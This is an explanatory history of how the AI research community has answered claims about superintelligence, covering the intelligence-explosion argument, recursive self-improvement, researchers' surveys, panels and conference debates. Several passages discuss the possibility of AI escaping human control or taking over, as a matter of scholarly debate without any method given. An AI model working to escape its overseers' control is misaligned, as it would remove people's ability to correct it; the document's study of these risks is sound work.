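# How AI researchers, conferences and professional bodies respond to claims about superintelligence

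## What is being claimed about superintelligence, and who makes up the AI research community?

Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system. The idea that somebody will entered the scientific literature in the 1960s, and AI researchers have had to decide how to respond to it ever since. For decades most of the discussion took place outside universities. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) found it mainly in internet forums, popular books and independent workshops, and suspected that its speculative flavour had put academics off. By 2026 several leading AI companies had made superintelligence a stated aim, and some of the people warning against it had worked at those companies.

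### Superintelligence, AGI and HLMI

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Good (1965) imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, used the term for a mind that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, which it describes as systems that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

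These wordings agree closely, but small changes to them matter. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), requires only that the AI outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, a bar that a system with large gaps in its abilities could clear. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, sets a much higher bar, requiring a system to beat large organised groups of experts. It gives, as a rough example, tens of thousands of well-coordinated specialists working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

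Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches ordinary people across most cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues use the median human as the standard, and add that the first AGI will be superhuman at many things because current models already are. Definitions differ beyond that rough core. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort the published definitions by whether the system must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by whether "general" covers anything at all, anything humans can do, or only economically valuable work. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

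Two people can watch the same system and disagree about whether AGI has arrived, as happened in 2023 when a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the two sides largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether that counted as AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will come also reflects different definitions.

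Survey researchers wanted a more precise term to ask about, so they use high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) defines HLMI as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents must consider whether this is feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. An earlier survey had asked only about a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical human, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) deliberately set a more demanding test. HLMI is stricter than AGI because it covers every task and adds a condition about cost. It also differs from superintelligence. A machine slightly better and slightly cheaper than every worker would qualify as HLMI without greatly outperforming anyone, and a brilliant system would fail the test if it cost more to run than the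 staff it replaced.

### Good's argument

Good argued that superintelligence would follow from the first machine to surpass every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so that machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* quotes the argument, including this proviso.

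Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones. An intelligence explosion is the very rapid rise in capability that this loop might cause. The loop can also continue without causing one. If the first round of redesign adds 10 points on some scale of ability, the second 5, the third 2.5 and so on, the total gain never reaches 20, however many rounds follow.

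Chalmers restated the argument in separate steps so that critics could see which one to attack. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His three premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will follow soon after, and that AI++ will follow soon after that. Each premise holds only if there are no "defeaters", his term for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to build others, such as a war or a decision not to proceed. He took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Chalmers also separated greater intelligence from greater speed. If AI systems that design their own hardware double its speed after two years of work, the next doubling takes them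 one year, the next six months, and the series 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to four years. He acknowledged that physical limits would cut the process short, but perhaps only at speeds far above the human brain's.

Claims about an intelligence explosion also differ in how fast they expect intelligence to grow, and the philosopher Thorstad (2024) compares several rates in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. If intelligence grew 2 percent a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would still take twenty years. Most authors mean something faster, hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising and intelligence approaches infinity at a finite date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousandfold increase before month 18, and grows without limit as month 18 approaches. Thorstad grants for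 the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he is sceptical of growth of this kind.

Part of the recursive self-improvement loop already exists. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and distinguished two activities described in the same terms. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed outside check, such as a test suite or a proof checker. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also rewrites the standard by which it judges improvement. Nearly all the papers concern the bounded kind. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) describes a small trial in which he, as an ordinary user, gave a commercial AI system one high-level prompt to train a language model from scratch. The system did so without further help, then improved the model when he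 asked. The new model was far weaker than the one that made it, so the trial is evidence that AI can carry out the routine steps, but little evidence of whether it can design a better successor alone.

### Four claims that people run together

A warning about superintelligence usually claims that superintelligence is possible, that it is near, that it is dangerous, and that development should therefore slow or stop. Each of these four claims needs its own support. An argument from the physics of brains is relevant to whether superintelligence is possible, but not to when it might arrive. Evidence of rapid progress helps in judging how near it is, but doesn't show whether people could control it.

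Yann LeCun shows how far the claims can come apart. LeCun won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2018, was chief AI scientist at Meta, and now chairs the company AMI Labs. He is a co-author of the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues, which proposes as the field's goal an AI that "can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do". Nobody sets that goal who thinks machines cannot surpass people. (The paper does argue that the way there is through specialised systems, and that humans are specialists too, so LeCun might object to the picture of a single mind that is better at everything.)

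LeCun rejects the other claims, that superintelligence is near and that it is dangerous. At a meeting in Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that outside mathematics and software, present AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, and that machines need a new kind of system to understand the physical world, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. This suggests that superintelligence is not near, though less firmly than a predicted date would. He was blunter about danger, calling an AI takeover of the world science fiction and saying that no all-powerful system will suddenly appear, because progress comes gradually, field by field. Earlier that month he had told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He also opposed slowing down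 AI development, and said that with proper safety standards it is safer than building jet aircraft.

Good combined the claims differently. He thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built within the twentieth century, and his proviso about docility shows that he saw the danger. But he treated the stakes as a reason to hurry, and opened his paper by declaring that human survival "depends on the early construction" of the machine.

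Being sure of the danger is not enough to conclude that a particular company should stop, because the answer also depends on what rivals do. Conitzer models this as a game in which two developers each choose whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a developer a benefit of 1, and each start does expected damage *r* to both. If both start, each ends with 1 − 2*r*. If only one starts, it gets 1 − *r* and the other gets −*r*. If neither starts, both get 0. Whatever the rival does, starting changes a developer's own result by 1 − *r*. When *r* is below one half, both start and both gain. When *r* is between one half and 1, each still does better by starting, although both would prefer that neither did, which is the Prisoner's Dilemma. When *r* is above 1, even a selfish developer does better by not starting.

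That assumes two starts do twice the damage of one. Conitzer then assumes instead that one start does all the damage. Now if the rival has already started, a developer gains by starting too, however large *r* is, because the damage will happen anyway. With *r* above 1 there are two stable outcomes: both developers start or neither does. Both are better off if neither starts, but it is hard to get each to trust that the other will hold back. Two people with the same estimate of the danger could disagree about a unilateral pause because they differ on whether a second start adds to the damage.

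### Who can answer

AI research has no licence or register of members, so people can disagree about who belongs to the community. Conitzer remembers a 2017 meeting at Asilomar in California where people fell into three groups: the technology industry, academic researchers, and futurists who reasoned from abstract frameworks. The academics avoided forecasts. By 2026, he writes, the groups had become much harder to tell apart. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, still draws a firm line between researchers and others. Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, asked him whether young researchers shared the fear of an existential threat. Jordan answered that researchers did not, and that the worried young people at AI companies were often not really engineers. By that definition many of the warnings come from outside the field, but largely because the definition excludes many of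 the people who give them.

Individual researchers have the most freedom. They can publish, sign letters, answer surveys, or resign. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that it and his former employer OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Researchers speak only for themselves, and those who share the same alarm can still hold different positions. At an event in October 2026 run by the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group that had to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. Everyone in the group was sceptical, but their conditions ranged from fixing cybersecurity holes, to understanding how to align advanced AI with human good, to making sure the AI would not take over the universe with space probes.

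The main conferences decide what counts as a contribution. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the largest in machine learning, and AAAI's annual meeting covers AI more broadly. Their organisers choose papers, speakers and workshops, and can set ethical rules for authors. Some conferences also accept position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting a new result. Acceptance means that a few reviewers thought a paper was worth presenting, and it does not commit other researchers to the paper's claims. The volunteers who run a conference in a given year also have no mandate to speak for the thousands who attend.

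Professional bodies can take positions because they have members, officers and procedures for issuing statements. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a scientific society that also organises a conference and can convene expert panels. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) keeps a code of ethics and comments on policy. IEEE, the engineers' institute, writes technical standards, and BCS, the British computing society, grants chartered status to practitioners. National academies such as the Royal Society advise governments. But many AI researchers belong to none of these bodies, and except at AAAI, most members work on something other than AI. Statements also have to pass a committee, which favours wording that few members will object to.

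Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, are the only group on this list that can slow development directly, by not training or not releasing a model. They also hold the best evidence. Chen and colleagues note that outsiders see only the self-improvement work that the labs choose to publish, so academics are judging the most advanced part of the subject from a selective sample. The labs also have commercial interests and competitors, and a chief executive's views may differ from those of the staff.

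### What AI can do as of December 2026

AI systems now write and repair large programs, produce new mathematics, and work for long periods without supervision. Genewein and colleagues list some of the results. OpenAI's AI proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids under an outside force, can break down in finite time. In October, OpenAI also released a batch of hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many of them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AI also produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems must take to solve, and a proposed proof, formalised in Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. In software, AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two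 weeks, and found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Chen and colleagues report that by May 2026 Anthropic's Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted, while people still chose most of the research directions. Conitzer finds it very hard to name a concrete task that AI researchers would confidently say AI will remain unable to do for long. No system yet outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and today's models are far better than people at some kinds of work but unreliable at others.

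## How did the field answer such claims before 2023?

AI's founders were the first to promise machines as capable as humans, and their first prominent critic was a philosopher. By 2009 the roles had largely reversed, with the boldest claims coming from outside the field and AI researchers playing them down.

### The founders' forecasts

In November 1957 Herbert Simon told an audience of operations researchers, in an address written with Allen Newell, that machines that think, learn and create already existed. Within a "visible future", he said, the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of the address, including four predictions for the next ten years: a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules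 barred it; a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem; a computer would write music that critics found aesthetically valuable; and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

Simon admitted that working examples were "still very few". He could point to a program that learned to tell two printed letters apart, one that found proofs in logic, one that designed small electric motors, and one that played checkers fairly well. His forecasts assumed that getting from these to chess championships would mostly take more work of the same kind. Two of the forecasts came true about thirty years late. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess.

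Bolder forecasts followed. In his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation*, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life*, a magazine read by millions, quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. According to the quotation, the machine would teach itself to genius level within months, and soon after that its powers would be incalculable. This put a date on Good's intelligence explosion, though Minsky later said that the magazine had misquoted him.

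### Dreyfus, Papert and a game of chess

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus came to examine these claims through his brother, who worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California. RAND hired Dreyfus to evaluate the AI programme that Newell and Simon headed (Brey, 2001). *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) compared the 1957 predictions with the results so far, two years before the predictions fell due. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell and Simon's chess program in 35 moves. On the prediction of an important new theorem, Dreyfus checked a reviewer's claim that a geometry program had found a proof the greatest mathematicians had missed for two thousand years. The theorem, about the angles of an isosceles triangle, was one of the first in Euclid, and Pappus had published the same proof around AD 300.

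Machine translation had followed the same course. Researchers had a mechanical dictionary working by 1954, and over the next ten years five US agencies spent about $16 million trying unsuccessfully to produce good translations. Dreyfus saw the same pattern in each case, an early and dramatic success followed by unexpected difficulties. He thought this happened because people rely on forms of thought that no one could program into a digital computer. A chess player is dimly aware of the whole board and notices where something promising is happening, whereas a program has to count through moves. People also separate the essential from the accidental and tolerate ambiguity. He concluded that AI was already close to its limit, and that going much further would take a different kind of machine, with the brain as the only existing model.

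Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, wrote a furious reply to Dreyfus. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) separated three assertions that Papert thought Dreyfus had mixed up: that there is some limit to what computers can do, that the field had stagnated, and that the limit was near. The first is true but useless unless someone says where the limit lies. On the second, Papert asked how Dreyfus was measuring progress and how much of it would count as refuting him. He wrote that watching what the machines could do was enough to show steady improvement. Papert also recounted a chess game. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and while his next article was in press, Papert arranged for him to play a program written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. Dreyfus lost badly. He protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965 and had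 made no prediction.

Papert also pointed out that Dreyfus shifted between two meanings of intelligence. Dreyfus had argued that a machine betting on horses must ignore some facts, such as whether a horse is allergic to goldenrod, and so would sometimes do worse than an intelligent human. Papert replied that any human bettor has the same weakness. Dreyfus had shown that a machine cannot be infallible, but he wrote as if he had shown that it could not reach ordinary human competence.

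Dreyfus was right about the forecasts, whose ten years were up by the time Papert wrote. He was wrong about the limits of digital computers, which went on to beat every human at chess and to translate well enough for daily use. In hindsight, Papert's best point was that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from those of the first decade, without asking what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Papert's main argument against Dreyfus, a sceptic, rested on observed performance, which later researchers would cite mostly against enthusiasts.

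### The Lighthill report and the funding cuts

The next critic was James Lighthill, a Cambridge expert on fluid dynamics who had never worked on AI. Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, wanted help deciding on requests for AI grants, as the AI pioneer John McCarthy explains in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, and its head asked Lighthill. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill acknowledged that he was offering a lay person's view after two months of reading and talking to people in the field.

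Lighthill divided AI into three parts. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines for reading print. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain. Category B, the building of robots and general problem-solvers, was supposed to connect the other two, and he judged it a failure. His main technical reason was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies with each further step a program considers. By Papert's own figures, a checkers program with about 7 legal moves per position faces 7⁶, or roughly 118,000, sequences when it looks six moves ahead, while a chess program with about 30 faces 30⁶, or 729 million. A general method that works on a toy problem therefore fails on a real one unless somebody adds detailed knowledge of that problem. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Lighthill report*, he predicted that over the next 25 years category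 A would become ordinary engineering, C would merge with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon B.

The council published the report in 1973 together with replies. The contents page of Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), in *Lighthill Report*, lists four respondents, including Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh. McCarthy objected that the report's categories left no room for what AI researchers mainly did, which was to study problem-solving apart from any application and from how brains do it. Lighthill's forecast about B turned out wrong, since general-purpose systems are now the centre of the field. His diagnosis of the programs he reviewed was fair, and it mattered more than the forecast. Britain cut off support for AI at all but a few universities.

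American funders were also cutting support. Funding for machine translation had dried up after a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reported in 1966 that human translators were cheaper and better. In 1970, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began funding a five-year project on understanding continuous speech. It came to regard the project as a failure and sharply reduced its support for speech research later in the decade. As a result, researchers soon learned to fear their own publicity, and in the long term the field developed the habit of judging projects on shared tests.

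### Researchers warn each other

In 1976 Drew McDermott, a young AI researcher, published a short, funny paper about his colleagues' bad habits. The best known of these is the use of what he called "wishful mnemonics". Programmers gave parts of their programs names such as "understand" or "theorem", which, according to Ireson-Paine's summary of the paper, described what they wanted the program to do rather than what it did. McDermott suggested renaming the "understand" routine G0034 and seeing whether anybody still believed that it understood anything. His targets included Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, which he thought would have caused much less needless excitement under a duller, more accurate name.

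Another habit was to describe the weaknesses of version one of a program as if version two had already been written. The second version never appeared, and because everybody assumed the problem was solved, nobody else worked on it. McDermott (1976) ended *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* by saying that people in other fields probably had equally bad faults, and that most AI workers were responsible people. These criticisms were not about superintelligence, but they gave researchers a way of answering large claims that they still use, which is to ask what a program does, regardless of what it is called.

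By 1984 AI was attracting heavy funding again, this time for expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) reproduces a panel that McDermott chaired at the 1984 AAAI conference. He opened with a worst case for the next five years, in which the Pentagon's autonomous vehicles would fail to roll, Japan's large "Fifth Generation" computing project would make no progress, companies would lose interest, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". Some people were already calling this the "AI Winter". McDermott did not think it likely, but he wanted the field to prevent it by disciplining itself and educating the public.

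Roger Schank of Yale offered himself as an example of overpromising. Ten years earlier, a colleague had told him he was promising too much, and he had answered that he could do it all in ten years. He said, "It's been ten years. I haven't done them." He now thought fifty might not be enough. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State recalled AI people saying they would clone the human mind, which had frightened him because it meant they were mistaking big theories for strong ones. He wanted researchers to list what they knew how to do, let others do it, and be equally clear about what remained unsolved.

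Others on the panel were calmer. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon doubted that disappointed customers would leave and expected them to become better informed instead. Ron Ohlander of DARPA put the chance of another cut like the one to speech research at "nil". In the audience, a man from a large company said that his group was already trying to drop the term "AI". The pessimists turned out to be closer to right. In 1987 the market for specialised AI computers collapsed and DARPA cut its AI spending again, and in 1992 the Fifth Generation project ended well short of its goals.

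One speaker, the *Science* journalist Mitchell Waldrop, raised the opposite problem. He had spent part of that week at a public seminar on AI, where he found people's fears as exaggerated as their hopes. He advised the researchers not to dismiss these fears as neurotic. Physicists were expected to think about arms control and chemists about toxic waste, he said, so the AI community should think about the human effects of its work. He said it should also take some kind of position, which AAAI did twenty-four years later.

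### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research set up the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures while he was president of AAAI. AAAI's published terms of reference name the people the panel was meant to answer: Good, for the intelligence explosion, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, for the "singularity", a point at which machine intelligence changes the world beyond prediction. They also mention films about machines that escape control. The panel was to respond to worries about loss of human control and separate the "myths" from the "potential realities". Horvitz and Bart Selman of Cornell chaired it. Its 25 members, nearly all prominent AI researchers, included Thomas Dietterich, Oren Etzioni, Andrew Ng and Peter Stone, who all reappear below.

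After some months of email and phone calls, most of the members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, on the California coast. The choice of place was partly symbolic, because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from different organisms. But Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, stressed that the biologists had faced a sudden breakthrough and paused their experiments, while AI had made "relatively graceful" progress, at a pace its own researchers found somewhat disappointing. Some panelists thought the urgency came from non-experts, and Horvitz and Selman mentioned *The Singularity Is Near*, a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, as an example.

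The panel doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion or a singularity, or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. It still recommended more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, to reduce unexpected outcomes. Some members wanted technical work to define "intelligence explosion" properly and distinguish its possible forms, to help judge how likely each was. The group on long-term concerns also proposed telling the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely and turning attention to shorter-term problems.

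Those last two recommendations are hard to reconcile. If the term still needed a definition before anyone could estimate the likelihood, the panel had little basis for assuring the public that the likelihood was low. Horvitz and Selman gave no probability, and their only argument for the scepticism was the field's steady progress. The scepticism is best read as the considered impression of 25 well-informed people, which carries some weight but less than an analysis would.

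The panel did better on nearer problems. It warned that criminals or hostile governments might use AI to write malware that learns and reasons. It believed this had not yet happened, but urged defensive research before there was evidence of such attacks. It also discussed who would be liable when an autonomous system did harm, and how people would respond to machines that express feelings they don't have. Horvitz, Selman and six other members presented the results in July 2009 at IJCAI, a large international AI conference (IJCAI, 2009).

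In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside the field alarmist. He wrote that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines were at last starting to see and hear. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, had made this possible. Its ideas were mostly thirty years old and had only needed far more computing power, so Papert's question about what a million times the capacity would do had been a good one. Selman noted that the field had not predicted this and that many researchers had given up on neural networks.

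Selman still saw gaps, including a lack of common sense, which he illustrated with a sentence from Etzioni: "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." A person knows at once that "it" refers to the table, but computers of the time usually could not tell. By 2019, language models answered about nine in ten such questions correctly.

### Bostrom's book and the replies to it

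Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. Brundage (2015) observed in a review that the long-term risks of AI had until then mostly been discussed in conference papers, edited volumes and journalism, and he thought the book clearer and more rigorous than anything before it. That spring, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek had published a newspaper article warning that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last. They compared the situation to receiving a message from a superior alien civilisation saying it would arrive in a few decades. Nobody would reply that it should call when it got here, they wrote, yet this was more or less how people were treating AI. The other three were physicists, but Russell was an AI researcher at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, which made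 it harder to say that the warnings came only from outside the field.

Critics often took the warnings to mean that superintelligence was close. Two advocates of risk research replied in *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, December 2014) that they expected high-level machine intelligence later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted safety work to start early because it would probably take several decades of research and coordination.

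In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that thousands of people went on to sign, including Horvitz, Selman, Dietterich and Yann LeCun. They could agree on it because it called only for research on making AI robust and beneficial and on avoiding "potential pitfalls", and did not mention superintelligence or extinction. A longer accompanying document listed research topics and cited the AAAI panel as a precedent.

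Dietterich, by then president of AAAI, and Horvitz set out their own view that October in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. Most of their article concerned software bugs, cyberattacks, systems that follow instructions too literally, and the difficulty of sharing control between people and machines. They also addressed the intelligence explosion, this time giving a reason for doubt. They wrote that runaway self-improvement goes against what computer scientists know about computational complexity, meaning the time and memory that learning and reasoning problems require. They allowed that self-design might still produce significant jumps in ability. Their position was more careful and less reassuring than the panel's six years earlier.

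Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, was more dismissive. He said in 2015 that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. The comparison spread widely because it is funny and implies both that the problem is remote and that people could deal with it when it came. Russell argued against it in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He pointed out that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas the world is putting enormous resources into making AI more capable. A closer comparison, he wrote, would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

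Horvitz had meanwhile set up a successor to the AAAI panel, hosted by Stanford University. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traced the project back to the panel and planned for a new group of experts to report on AI and its effects every few years. Peter Stone, another former member of the AAAI panel, chaired the first group, which reported in September 2016 and looked ahead to 2030. The group found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Few of those giving the warnings had said that the threat was imminent, so both sides could accept this finding and still disagree.

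### Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows

By February 2016, the argument was going on inside AAAI itself. According to *AAAI Safety Workshop Highlights* (Conn, 2016), the most contested talk at a workshop at its conference that month was by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, on why the singularity may never happen. The following month Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to settle part of the matter with an anonymous survey, which AAAI sent on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows. AAAI gives that title for significant contributions to AI, usually over ten years or more.

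Etzioni's survey had one question, which AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reproduces. He gave the Fellows Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when they thought we would achieve it. Eighty Fellows, or 41 percent, answered.

| Answer | Share of the 80 | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
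| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows together and counted 92.5 percent of the experts as putting superintelligence beyond the "foreseeable horizon". He presented the result in *MIT Technology Review* as evidence that few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity. He also printed some of the Fellows' comments, and BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* repeats several of them. One Fellow wrote, "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never." Another called Bostrom a professional scaremonger and compared him to Donald Trump.

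Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the headline could just as easily have been that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. They got there by adding the second and third rows. ("Inevitable" is too strong for someone who ticks "more than 25 years", but the arithmetic is right.)

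Dafoe and Russell mainly objected that Etzioni had never asked about danger. He had asked for a date and inferred that anyone who gave a distant one was not worried. This inference failed for Russell, who was worried but had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey. It also failed for Bostrom, who had written that the surveys in his book put too little weight on late dates. By Etzioni's reasoning, Dafoe and Russell said, people could ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. As an example of misplaced expert confidence, they cited Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of the day, who dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933. Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction.

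Dafoe and Russell also pointed out that Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about danger. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. That result contradicts Etzioni's headline, but only 29 replied, so "more than half" means about 15 people. Later surveys reached far more researchers.

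The two sides accepted the same numbers but disagreed about what "more than 25 years" implies. The answer is too broad to settle the question, since it covers both 2042 and 2742. Carmichael (2016) reported in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition* that many Fellows would have answered "several centuries" if that had been an option. If so, Etzioni's reading is the natural one for those Fellows, but the survey can't show how many there were. For a Fellow who had 2045 in mind and thought safety would take thirty years of work, the same answer would be a reason to start that work at once.

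Etzioni's position was less settled than his headline suggested. That year he told GeekWire that the idea of existential risk "just has no foundation", but he told Carmichael that malevolent AI was a reasonable thing to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years. Going by the second statement, he and Russell differed mostly about when the work should start. In a response printed under their article, Etzioni apologised for quoting the Trump remark, said that he and his critics agreed on the need for data, and left the rest to be settled over time.

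The poll's first ten years ended in March 2026 without superintelligence, as all 80 respondents had expected, and the 25-year mark is in 2041. The evidence Etzioni gave for thinking progress would be slow has held up less well. His institute had offered a $50,000 prize for a program that could pass the multiple-choice part of a New York eighth-grade science exam. 8,000 teams entered, but none scored above 60 percent. Three years later, the institute's own system, Aristo, scored above 90 percent.

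### Asilomar again

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought researchers, executives and philosophers to Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met in 2009. They agreed on 23 principles for AI, each supported by at least 90 percent of participants. Most dealt with issues such as transparency, privacy and an arms race in autonomous weapons, but the last five were about the long term. One was that, since there was no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Another was that systems that improve themselves recursively should be subject to strict safety and control measures, and a third was that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. None of the five gave a date. The participants were willing to write rules for an intelligence explosion, which the researchers at the 2009 meeting had thought improbable enough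 to reassure the public about.

Many researchers remained unconvinced. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2021) classified the different kinds of scepticism, compared them with scepticism about other scientific findings, and proposed ways of reducing them. He wanted to educate AI researchers to be more concerned about the risks, whereas the AAAI panel had wanted to use education to calm the public's fears.

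## Why does the field judge progress by benchmarks?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. AI researchers came to rely on benchmarks largely because funders had stopped trusting their promises. After its earlier disappointment with speech research, DARPA began in the 1980s to organise new projects around tests scored by someone other than the researchers. This approach, called the common task method, later spread to most of the field.

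### How the common task method works

Suppose the task is to turn recorded speech into text. The organisers collect recordings with correct transcripts and publish most of them, so that every team can train its system on the same data. They keep the rest as a hidden test set. They also fix one metric in advance, usually the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. A system that makes one mistake of each kind in a ten-word sentence has an error rate of 30 percent. Each team then submits its system, or the system's answers, to an independent scorer, who works out the error rates and publishes a ranking.

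Each part of the method prevents a specific mistake or trick. If the teams used different recordings, the winner might just have had easier ones. If they could see the test set, a program could do well by memorising the answers. If every team chose its own metric, each could pick one on which it came first. The scorer is independent because people who have spent years on a system are bad at judging it.

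Many tests now called benchmarks have only some of these parts. Companies usually train their new language models on private data, and often run the tests and announce the scores themselves. Outsiders can still compare scores across companies, but they have to trust each company on points that the independent scorer used to check.

### From ALPAC to ImageNet

The history goes back to the 1966 report that ended most American funding for machine translation. The committee that wrote it, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), had readers rate human and machine translations of the same Russian texts, and the machine translations did worse. The committee's chair, Bell Labs engineer John Pierce, thought the field was prone to "glamor and deceit", meaning that researchers won funding with impressive theories of language but could not produce good translations. In 1969 he criticized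 speech recognition too, comparing its appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline.

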